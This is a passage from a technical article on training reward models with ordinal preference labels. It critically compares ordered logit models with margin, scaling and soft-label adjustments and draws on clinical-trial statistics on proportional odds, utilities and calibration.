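| Plain Bradley-Terry | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Margin | +0.27 | +0.73 |
| Scaling | +0.12 | +0.36 |
| Soft label | −0.13 | +0.07 |
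| Cumulative model | −0.44 | +0.73 |

The margin loss and the cumulative model work the same way for "much better", because no higher label exists and both have a threshold at 3. Under the cumulative model, though, "slightly better" is evidence that a gap of 2 is too large, while the margin loss widens that gap further.

Published comparisons of these adjustments are limited. In Meta's test, margins raised a helpfulness reward model's accuracy from 62.5% to about 63%. The larger margins helped most on pairs labelled "significantly better" but also pushed the rewards towards two extremes. In NVIDIA's comparison, scaling improved on plain Bradley-Terry overall, but the margin loss did not. Apple found that soft labels worked better than margins.

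Apple also collected separate grades for each answer on instruction following, truthfulness, harmlessness and verbosity, using three-level scales. Training the reward model to predict these grades as well as the preference improved its accuracy. Apple again combined the two in its next report, also called *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

### Labels as shares of the population

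A developer can estimate a soft label from raters' votes instead of choosing it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes using the share of raters who prefer the first answer, so seven votes out of ten give a label of 0.7. Liu and colleagues extend this idea to a single rater's graded labels. They give each label a value Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and use Z as p in the soft-label loss.

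Liu and colleagues' method requires that, for every pair, the average of Z over raters equal the share of the population that prefers the first answer. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first answer and Z can be 0, 0.5 or 1, the condition holds when 60% of raters choose 1 and 40% choose 0.5. They call this condition the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

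This condition is a cardinal assumption, as Stevens's test shows. Suppose 10% of raters say that A is slightly worse, 10% say the answers are the same, 50% say A is slightly better and 30% say it is better. If the five labels, from worse to better, are given values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the average is 0.75. If the values are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, it is 0.77. Both sets of values keep the labels in the same order, but at most one of the averages can equal the true share. Liu and colleagues use 0.75 for "slightly better" in their proposed instructions to raters and 0.8 in their experiments.

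The method also combines two different quantities, the strength of a preference and the number of people who have it. Suppose every rater thinks A is slightly better. All of them would pick A if they had to choose, so the share of people who prefer A is 1, but the average label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues' proposed instructions avoid this conflict by asking raters to estimate how many people would prefer each answer. For datasets with ordinary labels, a developer could test the condition by asking a second group of raters to choose the better answer in each of the same pairs, then comparing the shares with the average labels.

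If the condition holds, finer labels help. When 80% of people prefer A, a binary label has a variance of 0.16, while the three-valued label in the example has a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that switching from binary to finer labels never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

Their first experiment starts from a dataset of 80,000 comparisons. A strong 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "population" probability for each pair, and the team generated binary, three-level and five-level labels that satisfy the condition. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, with five runs for each combination. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench:

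| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle label. The repeated runs make this convincing evidence that less noisy labels improve reward models. But the labels satisfied the condition by construction, so the experiment can't show whether human labels satisfy it.

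In the second experiment, the team varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little between 0% and 75% ties, but models trained only on ties learned nothing useful. Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. For Gemma, the average loss against the true probabilities fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Ties therefore help keep the rewards from becoming too extreme.

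Liu and colleagues reject the Rao–Kupper model for learning rewards. They argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, that the threshold is another setting to tune, and that a five-level version would need three thresholds. The first argument is reasonable if only the ranking matters. The others are weaker, since a developer can estimate thresholds during training, and Agresti's symmetric model needs only two for five labels.

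### Thresholds learned with the rewards

In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models using learned thresholds on the difference between two answers' rewards. Their main loss is the negative log-likelihood of the ordered logit model, with a penalty on the thresholds. They also tested the all-threshold loss and a version of the main loss without the symmetry constraint.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their work as the first principled mathematical framework for training reward models on such labels, but the mathematics is older. Their symmetric model is Agresti's cumulative logit model, with a language model supplying the two rewards. Cattelan reports that Böckenholt and Dillon used a model with five response categories in 1997, for taste tests of drinks and preferences for cigarette brands. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) includes a four-label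 cumulative model among its standard examples and credits it to Agresti. Liu and colleagues cite two 2024 projects that applied the Rao–Kupper model to preference learning for language models. Afsharrad and colleagues cite general work on ordinal regression, but not Agresti or Rao and Kupper. Their contribution is to fit the model to a modern reward model with seven labels, show how the scale can grow without limit, and compare the result with the three hand-made adjustments.

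The training labels don't quite match the model's assumptions. The number of training pairs suggests that the team kept the HelpSteer2 pairs labelled 0, which the model treats as "about equal". But those zeros come from averaging the labels of raters who disagreed, so the thresholds around zero partly reflect the averaging rule. Training on each rater's own label would avoid this.

### The benchmark results

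Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with six methods, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table compares the overall scores of their preferred method, the symmetric model, with the best of the three adjustments in each case:

| Training data and base model | RewardBench: symmetric | RewardBench: best adjustment | RM-Bench: symmetric | RM-Bench: best adjustment |
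|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaling) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaling) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaling) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaling) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaling) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

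The symmetric model beats the best adjustment in seven of the twelve cases. This comparison is demanding because a developer doesn't know in advance which adjustment will do best. Averaged over the twelve cases, the symmetric model scores 71.1, compared with 69.4 for scaling, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. The reported advantage of 2–5% is roughly right on average but isn't consistent from case to case.

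The other two ordinal methods did worse than scaling and margins. The all-threshold loss averages 68.0, and the model without the symmetry constraint averages 67.6. Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric model's advantage as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But the asymmetric model can represent any symmetric solution, and it has only three extra parameters to estimate from thousands of pairs, so overfitting seems unlikely to explain a gap of 3.5 points. Training difficulties or ordinary variation between runs are more plausible explanations, and either could also affect the comparison with scaling and margins.

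The printed formula for the all-threshold loss also assigns positive labels to the wrong intervals. A pair labelled +1 gets the same target as a pair labelled 0, while negative labels get the correct targets. This may be only a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the all-threshold loss had an unfair disadvantage.

Every run used the same random seed, so the tables don't directly measure how much results vary between runs. Repeating the experiment with five seeds, as Liu and colleagues did, would show whether the average gain of about two points is real. The results suggest that the symmetric model is at least competitive with the adjustments and doesn't require the developer to choose their numbers.

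### Predicting the strength of a preference

Ordinal models should have a clearer advantage in predicting the label itself. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the symmetric model, using Llama, predicts about 55% of labels exactly and 85% to within one level on HelpSteer3 validation data. On 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, it predicted 29.7% exactly and 72.5% to within one level, compared with 60.2% and 95.7% on its training pairs. HelpSteer3 is much larger, which may explain part of the gap between the datasets.

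HelpSteer2's published validation set has about 450 pairs if the zeros are included, so the team may also have used the test pairs to choose which version of the model to keep.

The next experiment asked whether a developer could get the same benefit by training an ordinary reward model first and adding thresholds later. The team froze the models trained with the three adjustments, fitted thresholds to their reward differences and predicted the labels of the test pairs. The first row of the table is a simple reference point, calculated from the distribution of labels in HelpSteer2-Preference:

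| Method | Exact | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | about 22% | about 55% | about 1.4 |
| Scaling, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric model, trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Joint training clearly beats always predicting 0, so the model has learned something about the strength of preferences. All three alternatives do worse than that constant guess, which suggests that the fitting procedure was poor rather than that their rewards contain no information about strength.

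The procedure has two weaknesses. First, it fits thresholds but no *slope*, a number that multiplies all the reward differences. The ordered logit model assumes a fixed amount of noise, so when rewards are several times too large, its predictions are far too confident, and the fit shifts the thresholds to reduce the loss from badly ranked pairs. A slope would correct the scale directly. Second, the team fitted the thresholds on the reward models' training pairs, where reward differences are likely to be larger than on new pairs. For the margin model, the share of predictions within one level fell from 77.8% on training pairs to 48.7% on test pairs.

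The claim that joint training is essential remains unproven until someone runs a fairer test, which would fit a slope and three thresholds on pairs held out from training.

### How large the errors are

Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how badly the models ranked the RewardBench pairs that they got wrong. For each error, they subtracted the preferred answer's reward from the other answer's reward. They compared the symmetric model with a plain Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't appear in the main tables:

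| Model | Errors | Average error margin | Largest error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 433 | 3.827 | about 20 |
| Symmetric model | 282 | 0.501 | about 2.5 |

They interpret the 87% fall in the average margin as evidence of better calibration and expect it to make the reward safer for training a policy. But the margins are in reward units, and the two models' rewards are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the symmetric model's rewards small, and the plain model has no such penalty.

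Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6, without changing any rankings. Those are almost exactly the symmetric model's figures, so a difference in scale could account for nearly all of the drop in error margins. To separate the effect of scale from the severity of the errors, the team could have divided each error margin by the typical reward gap on pairs that the same model ranked correctly.

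The plain model's large margins do show that its probabilities are overconfident. A reward difference of 3.8 implies a 98% chance that the favoured answer wins, yet in these pairs it lost. A developer could correct much of this overconfidence by dividing the rewards by a constant, as people often do to calibrate classifiers. For policy training, standardising the rewards or raising the penalty weight β has a similar effect.

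The drop from 433 errors to 282 is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on scale. But it comes from one run with Llama and HelpSteer2, the combination where the symmetric model had its largest advantage on RewardBench.

### Wrong labels

The last experiments tested the symmetric model with deliberately corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. The team either moved a share of the labels up or down one level at random or replaced a share with random labels. With clean labels, the model's overall RewardBench score was 84.3.

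| Share of labels changed | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The model was robust to shifting labels by one level, but these were mild errors. Such a shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference. RewardBench only tests which answer gets the higher reward, so the shifts left most of the relevant information intact.

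The scores also give a rough idea of how much results vary. Changing every label gave a better score than changing three quarters of them, and the score for reasoning tasks rose from 72.6 to 88.1. More noise shouldn't help that much, so differences of a few points between methods in the main tables could easily be due to chance.

Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level changes systematic and suggest that the learned thresholds absorb the bias. But the changes went up and down equally often, so they introduced no consistent bias except at the ends of the scale. A better test would make every preference one level stronger, as if raters exaggerated. Symmetric thresholds could adapt to much of that, but not to a shift of every label one level towards the second answer, which would require thresholds that aren't symmetric around zero. The team also didn't train any other method on the corrupted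 labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinal models tolerate bad labels better than Bradley-Terry models.

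## Whether one shift describes every grade

Real grades may not follow the proportional odds assumption, under which a change in quality multiplies the odds of a grade above a threshold by the same factor at every threshold. For example, a rewrite could make terrible grades much rarer without making top grades more common. Medical statisticians have argued about the assumption for decades because many clinical trials record outcomes on ordered scales from death to full recovery.

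### Cutting the scale at each point

An analyst can cut a scale with K categories into a lower and a higher part in K − 1 places. For two groups, each cut gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a higher outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. Under proportional odds, all K − 1 odds ratios are equal apart from chance.

Uddin, Bashir and Kahan (2023), in *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes in COVID-19*, illustrate this with an invented trial of two treatments:

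| | Control | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 10% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Alive on a ventilator | 35% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| Alive without a ventilator | 55% | 64.7% | 62.5% |
| Odds ratio for being alive | | 1.50 | 4.33 |
| Odds ratio for being alive without a ventilator | | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| Common odds ratio | | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A proportional odds model gives a single figure, the *common odds ratio*, which is a weighted average of the separate odds ratios for each cutoff on the outcome scale. Two treatments can both have a common odds ratio of 1.50 even though one prevents about a third of deaths and the other prevents three quarters.

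In a reward model, the log of the common odds ratio corresponds to a difference in latent reward between the two groups, here 0.41. The groups could be answers from two policies, or answers with and without some feature, such as a warning.

### What trials gain by keeping every category

Clinical trial researchers often merge the categories of an ordered scale into two. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 144 trials from four leading medical journals and found that this was done in a third of them. AI developers do the same when they reduce grades to "good" and "bad".

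Merging categories discards information. For treatment 1 above, a trial needs 764 patients to detect the effect reliably using all three categories, but 2,526 using only "alive" and "dead". Real trials have also gained from keeping the full scale. SCAST, a trial of lowering blood pressure after a stroke, used proportional odds regression for its main analysis of disability. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* (Murray, Sandset and colleagues, 2011) reports a gain equivalent to more than doubling the sample size.

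CRASH, a trial of corticosteroids after head injury, found that the drugs increased deaths. Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011), in *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, reanalysed the outcomes of 9,554 of its patients after six months:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for a worse outcome | Wald statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Death against survival | 1.27 | 4.16 |
| Unfavourable against favourable outcome, the usual split | 1.09 | 1.66 |
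| Anything worse than good recovery against good recovery | 1.12 | 2.26 |
| Proportional odds model | 1.15 | 3.41 |

The Wald statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are statistically significant. Roozenbeek and colleagues divide a Wald statistic of 3.41 by one of 1.66 and call the result a 2.05-fold gain in information. They report a 2.56-fold gain for a method that moves the cut according to each patient's prognosis, but dividing that method's Wald statistic of 3.69 by 1.66 gives a gain of only 2.2.

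These ratios overstate the gain in precision because the proportional odds model also estimated a larger effect than the usual split did. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the gain in precision was equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many patients. The split between death and survival had a higher Wald statistic than the ordinal model, but an analyst rarely knows in advance which split will show the effect best.

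The amount of information lost by merging grades depends on where the cut falls. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, analysed 148 patients with outcomes on a seven-level scale. Compared with a study that kept the whole scale, one that merged the levels would need 1.8 times as many patients with the best cut and 10.6 times as many with the worst.

A sample-size formula by the statistician John Whitehead allows a similar calculation for grades. If proportional odds holds and the effect is small, the information in the grades is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares, where each share is the fraction of answers given that grade. Five equally common grades give 0.96. Merging grades 1–3 into one group and 4–5 into another lowers this to 0.72, so a developer would need a third more graded answers to make up the loss. Separating only the 5s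 from the rest lowers it to 0.48, which doubles the number needed.

### Detecting an effect and describing it

Some trial teams merge categories because they worry that proportional odds doesn't hold. Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025), in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*, argue that this worry is misplaced when a trial tests whether a treatment has any effect. If it has none, both groups have the same distribution of outcomes, so every odds ratio is 1 and proportional odds holds. The test therefore keeps its usual 5% rate of false positives.

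Selman and colleagues say that a violation can raise this rate, but that could happen only under a different null hypothesis, in which the treatment has effects that cancel out on average.

A violation does affect the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Long and colleagues simulated a five-category outcome. When the treatment shifted the whole scale, the ordinal test was more powerful than a chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the categories. When the treatment had opposite effects in different parts of the scale, and the common odds ratio was exactly 1, the ordinal test detected the effect only 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate.

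Choosing between the two tests after checking proportional odds in the same data is worse than committing to either test beforehand. In the simulations, choosing this way raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%.

Long and colleagues also numbered the categories and ran an ordinary t test, which had nearly the same power as the ordinal test even in small samples. Howcroft and Rieser found that a linear model needed about twice as many texts as an ordinal one, but their simulated ratings varied by rater and by text, while Long and colleagues compared two simple groups and made the categories equally common in one of them. For a quick check of whether two policies get different grades, a t test probably loses little power.

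Long and colleagues argue that no single number faithfully describes an effect when the odds ratios clearly differ between cuts. They recommend plotting the odds ratio at every cut instead of relying on a formal test of proportional odds, because most trials are too small for that test to detect violations. Reward-model datasets often have the opposite problem. With 100,000 grades, the test can reject proportional odds over differences too small to matter, so the plot is useful there too.

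### RESCUEicp and a policy with fewer terrible answers

RESCUEicp enrolled 408 people with brain injuries whose skull pressure stayed dangerously high despite treatment. Surgeons removed a large section of skull from patients in one group, while the other group continued with medical care. The results after six months give a different odds ratio at each cut:

| Outcome better than | Surgery | Medical care | Odds ratio |
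|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 73.1% | 51.1% | 2.61 |
| Vegetative state | 64.7% | 48.9% | 1.91 |
| Lower severe disability | 42.8% | 34.6% | 1.42 |
| Upper severe disability | 27.4% | 26.6% | 1.04 |
| Lower moderate disability | 17.4% | 16.5% | 1.07 |
| Upper moderate disability | 4.0% | 6.9% | 0.56 |

Surgery saved many lives but hardly changed the chance of an outcome better than severe disability. For every 100 patients, about 22 more survived with surgery, including 6 in a vegetative state and 8 who depended on others for care. The common odds ratio of about 1.65 misleadingly suggests a moderate benefit across the scale.

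The apparent harm at the top of the scale is much less certain. It is based on 8 good recoveries after surgery and 13 after medical care, and at 12 months the surgical group had slightly more good recoveries. Long and colleagues still think that reporting only the common odds ratio could be misleading, because the benefit was so uneven.

A change in a policy could have a similar effect. Suppose developers train a chatbot to avoid terrible answers, and it becomes more cautious in general:

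| Grade | Old policy | New policy | Odds ratio for a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.75 |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 1.71 |
| 3 | 20% | 35% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 20% | 15% | |

The common odds ratio is about 1.08, so a model with only one shift shows almost no difference between the policies. But the new policy gives a quarter as many terrible answers as the old one, and also fewer excellent ones.

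If cautious wording makes both 1s and 5s rarer, a reward model with one latent reward can't represent this and will learn a small effect in one direction or the other. On the latent scale, the pattern looks like a narrower spread of quality, though raters who differ in how noisy their judgements are can also produce it.

### The COVID-19 trials

Uddin and colleagues reviewed 16 trials of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. The trials provided 38 comparisons, each with a common odds ratio. The review compared these with the odds ratios at three clinically important cuts:

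| Outcome | Comparisons where the two differed by more than 25% | Average difference of the common odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 55% | −16.8% |
| Alive without a ventilator | 37% | −8.4% |
| Alive and out of hospital | 24% | +3.6% |

The percentages in the middle column are weak evidence against proportional odds, because chance alone can produce large differences. Harrell simulated ten trials of 210 patients in which the true odds ratio was 0.3 at all six cuts. The estimates ranged from 0.13 to 1.00, and 31 of the 60 were more than 25% away from 0.3. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of their count is due to chance.

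The average difference for survival is better evidence, since its 95% confidence interval (−28.7% to −2.9%) excludes zero. The difference was larger, at −27.5%, in the trials whose investigators had tested proportional odds and found no violation, so those tests offered little reassurance.

This is partly because categories with more patients have more influence on the common odds ratio, and few patients in these trials died. Uddin and colleagues conclude that a favourable common odds ratio isn't evidence of fewer deaths. They suggest using a simple two-category outcome where feasible, although this requires larger trials.

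A reward model can have the same weakness if raters reserve the lowest grade for rare but dangerous answers. If only 1% of answers get that grade, the other grades largely determine what the model learns. A developer who cares especially about the dangerous answers could train a separate model to identify them, but would need enough examples.

### Harrell's defence of proportional odds

The biostatistician Frank Harrell is one of the model's strongest defenders. Harrell (2020), in *Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal*, argues that the common odds ratio still has a useful meaning when the assumption fails. It closely tracks the *concordance probability*, the chance that a random patient from one group does better than a random patient from the other, counting ties as half. If OR is the common odds ratio, this probability is approximately

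OR^0.65 / (1 + OR^0.65)

Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, tested the formula on 8,400 simulated datasets, many of which strongly violated the proportional odds assumption. The average error was 0.004, and it rose to only 0.008 when the two groups had normal distributions with different spreads. For the RESCUEicp trial, the formula converts an odds ratio of 1.65 to a concordance probability of 0.58, the same value obtained by directly comparing all pairs of patients.

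The Wilcoxon test, a standard way to compare two groups by ranks, uses the same probability. Harrell points out that many reviewers accept this test without asking about proportional odds, so they have little reason to reject the model. He also quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who argues that anyone willing to accept either of two cuts should accept a compromise between them. But Senn's argument doesn't apply to someone who would accept only one of the cuts, such as a developer mainly concerned about dangerous answers.

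Harrell also argues that the common odds ratio can be more accurate at a given cut than a separate odds ratio for that cut. The separate estimate is roughly unbiased but noisy, so a more precise estimate can be closer to the truth despite some bias. In his data on 148 patients, the common odds ratio was the better estimate at a typical cut unless it was wrong by a factor of at least about 1.5. This threshold was 1.34 at one cut and 2.77 at another.

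This argument gets weaker as data accumulate. With 100 times as many patients, those factors would shrink to about 1.03 and 1.11. A large set of grades can therefore support separate odds ratios for common features, such as length. For rare features, the single shift may still give better estimates.

Harrell accepts that the common odds ratio can point in the opposite direction from a treatment's effect on deaths. So his defence is much stronger for using the ratio to decide which of two groups tends to do better overall than for using it to describe what happens at a particular grade.

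### Weights that come from frequencies

In "The Fallacy of Ordinal Endpoints" (2026), episode 50 of a podcast from the clinical trial design firm Berry Consultants, the statisticians Scott and Lindsay Berry argue that an ordinal analysis uses more than the order of the categories. They show that testing for an effect with a proportional odds model is equivalent to giving each category a numerical weight and comparing the two groups' average weights. The weights depend on how common the categories are.

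The link to the Wilcoxon test gives a simple formula for these weights:

weight of grade k = share of grades below k + half the share of grades equal to k

The step between neighbouring grades is therefore half their combined share. Pooling the grades from the two chatbot policies gives shares of 12.5%, 12.5%, 27.5%, 30% and 17.5% for grades 1 to 5. The step from 1 to 2 is 0.125 and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.2875, so the second counts 2.3 times as much, although nobody chose that ratio.

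Reward models start training with the same grade weights. If an ordered logit model initially predicts the dataset's overall grade shares for every answer, each grade's push on the reward, P(lower grade) − P(higher grade), equals (2 × the grade's weight) − 1. Suppose a dataset has 2% 1s, 3% 2s, 15% 3s, 40% 4s and 40% 5s. The difference in push between a 4 and a 5 is then 16 times the difference between a 1 and a 2. As the model learns to tell answers apart, the pushes come to depend on its predictions for each answer.

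If proportional odds holds, the weights do not distort the estimated shift, because the shift is the same at every cut. They matter when the shift differs between cuts, as it does for the two chatbot policies.

The Berrys still use the model, and their experience suggests that frequency weights can be reasonable or quite unsuitable. The COVID-19 trial REMAP-CAP used a 23-level scale that combined death with days free of organ support, such as ventilation. With the best and worst outcomes set 1 apart, the model put a gap of 0.3 between dying and surviving with organ support for the full 21 days, the same as the gap for about 15 fewer days of support. Clinicians who saw these weights found them fairly reasonable.

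The REMAP-CAP team also tried a new scale that recorded milder states each day, such as needing oxygen on an ordinary ward. Patients often moved between the mild states, so these moves dominated the results. The clinicians strongly disagreed with giving these moves so much weight, and the team abandoned the scale.

Merging categories also assigns weights to them. Stroke researchers often count the best three of seven disability levels as success, which gives weights of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. A patient who needs some help with daily life then counts the same as one who has died, and Scott Berry doubts that anyone values the outcomes that way.

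### Partial proportional odds

One remedy is to let the size of the shift vary between cuts. A *partial proportional odds* model does this for some or all features. Williams (2016), in *Understanding and interpreting generalized ordered logit models*, uses another common name for this family of models. For an answer x, a reward model could use

P(grade > k) = σ(r(x) + δ_k(x) − τ_k)

Here r is the shared latent reward and δ_k is an adjustment for the cut above grade k. Setting every δ_k to zero restores proportional odds. Selman and colleagues describe an unconstrained version, where the adjustments vary freely, and a constrained version, where they follow a pattern. In a simple pattern, the adjustments would rise or fall steadily along the scale, so the model could learn that caution removes both 1s and 5s.

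The extra flexibility requires more data. In Harrell's dataset of 148 patients, the proportional odds model scored better than both the partial model and an unordered classifier on a standard measure of expected fit to new data. He recommends starting from one shared shift and letting the adjustments grow only as far as the data support them. For a reward model, this means penalising large values of δ_k.

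Harrell simulated this compromise with three outcome categories and true odds ratios of 1.56 and 2.25. With 100 patients in each group, these were the typical errors in the estimated log odds ratios:

| Model | Error at the lower cut | Error at the upper cut |
|---|---|---|
| One shared shift | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| Moderate penalty on the adjustment | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| Almost no penalty | 0.308 | 0.280 |

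Most of the improvement came from allowing different shifts at all, and the penalty added only a little.

A reward model also has problems that a small trial analysis may avoid. The unconstrained model needs about as many parameters as a classifier. The constrained version adds only one output, but its predictions can still be inconsistent. For an unusual answer, it might predict a higher chance of a grade above 4 than of a grade above 3, which would make the probability of a 4 negative.

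The partial model also gives separate log-odds for each cut instead of a single reward. Training the policy requires one number, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each cut.

### Explicit utilities

Clinical researchers make that decision openly by assigning each category a *utility*, a number that represents how desirable it is. The Berrys' firm helped design DAWN, a stroke trial that used utilities of 1, 0.91, 0.76, 0.65, 0.33, 0 and 0 for the seven levels of disability, from no symptoms to death. The design team took these utilities from a study of patients' quality of life and a study of economic costs, and the two studies gave almost the same values.

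Investigators from another stroke trial, MR CLEAN, objected that patients don't all share those values, and preferred a proportional odds model. The Berrys reply that this model also applies one set of weights to everyone, and that these weights are unreported. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular utilities are right. Long and colleagues note that published utilities for the same scale vary with the country, the patients and the method of measurement, and recommend using utilities to supplement the ordinal analysis.

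For a reward model, the utility of an answer is the sum of each grade's utility multiplied by its predicted probability. The choice of utilities can decide which of the two chatbot policies is better:

| Utilities for grades 1 to 5 | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Terrible answers are very costly: 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Excellent answers are very valuable: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

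A developer could estimate utilities by asking users to choose between gambles. Suppose a grade of 1 has utility 0 and a 5 has utility 1. If a user is indifferent between a guaranteed 3 and a gamble with a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 1, the utility of a 3 is 0.7. This takes extra data, and the values may differ between users and tasks. For instance, a mistake in a medical answer may do far more harm than a dull line in a poem. Using utilities also brings back the ceiling that the mean grade has, because no answer can score higher than a guaranteed 5.

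Utilities can't change how a proportional odds model ranks single answers, because for any two answers, the grade distribution of the one with the higher latent reward stochastically dominates the other's. Utilities change only the distances between rewards, but this can still change which policy has the higher average. For utilities to affect the choice between single answers, the developer has to predict the grades with a classifier or a partial proportional odds model, both of which have more parameters.

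## Calibration and differences between raters

The reward is calculated by multiplying predicted probabilities by utilities, so an error in a probability carries over into the reward. A developer can find such errors by holding back some graded answers from training and comparing the model's predictions with the raters' grades.

### Checking each threshold

Take 1,000 held-back answers for which an ordinal model makes roughly the same predictions, and count how many got a grade above each threshold:

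| Grade | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 97% | 97% |
| Above 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Above 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Above 4 | 20% | 10% |
| Mean grade | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The model's mean grade matches the raters' exactly, but the model predicts twice as many 5s as they gave. With 1,000 answers, chance rarely moves any of these percentages by more than 3 points. With 50, it would move the 60% figure by 10 points or more about one time in five.

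A calibration test must use answers from outside the training set. If a developer trains with the all-threshold loss and no penalty on the thresholds, training stops when the average predicted chance of a grade above k equals the observed share of such grades. The model then looks calibrated on the training set as a whole, even if it is too confident about good answers and too pessimistic about bad ones.

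Errors can also cancel between groups, so *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* goes too far in claiming that well-calibrated scores have no position bias relative to people "by definition". Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of winning in a set of comparisons, and people prefer A in 50% of them when A comes first and in 70% when it comes second. If each order is equally common, the judge is calibrated on average but favours whichever answer comes first more than people do. Checking calibration separately for each order, type of prompt and group of raters exposes such errors.

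### The ranked probability score

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) combines all the thresholds into one number for each graded answer. For a grade y on a scale with K grades, it is

RPS = sum over k = 1 to K − 1 of [P(grade ≤ k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²

where 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the grade is at or below k and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

The two earlier classifiers with equal cross-entropy each gave the correct grade, a 4, a probability of 0.3. The first put the remaining 0.7 on 5, and the second put it on 1. The first classifier's running totals are 0, 0, 0 and 0.3, and the correct totals are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its RPS is 0.7² = 0.49. The second classifier's totals are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so its RPS is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47.

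If a model puts all its probability on one grade, the RPS is the number of steps between that grade and the real one, so every step counts equally. A developer who worries most about terrible answers can give the first threshold more weight. With any positive weights, the expected score is still lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities.

A poor RPS doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration. If all 1,000 answers in the table have the same true chances, the average score is 0.44. Disagreement among the grades accounts for 0.42 of this, and the two wrong predictions add only 0.02. The RPS is useful for comparing models on the same grades, and the table shows which of a model's predictions are wrong.

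### What each treatment can calibrate

The treatments make different predictions, so a developer can check different things:

| Model | Prediction to compare with held-back data |
|---|---|
| Nominal | the share of answers with each grade |
| Cardinal | the mean grade |
| Ordinal | the share of grades above each threshold |
| Bradley-Terry | how often the favoured answer wins |

A regression model gives probabilities only if the developer adds an assumption about the spread of grades. If the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, as is usually assumed, a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1 put 16% of the probability above 5.5, where there are no grades.

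A Bradley-Terry model's win probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even if its rewards don't show whether any answer is acceptable, because the zero point of the rewards is set by convention. *DIAL* (2026), a method for combining judge models, makes each judge's scores for a set of items add up to zero. Suppose three answers have scores of 1, 0 and −1, and a developer adds a fourth that is two units better than the best. To keep the sum at zero, the original scores drop to 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75, even though those answers haven't changed. Giving zero a fixed meaning requires other information, such as grades for some of the answers or comparisons with a reference answer of known quality.

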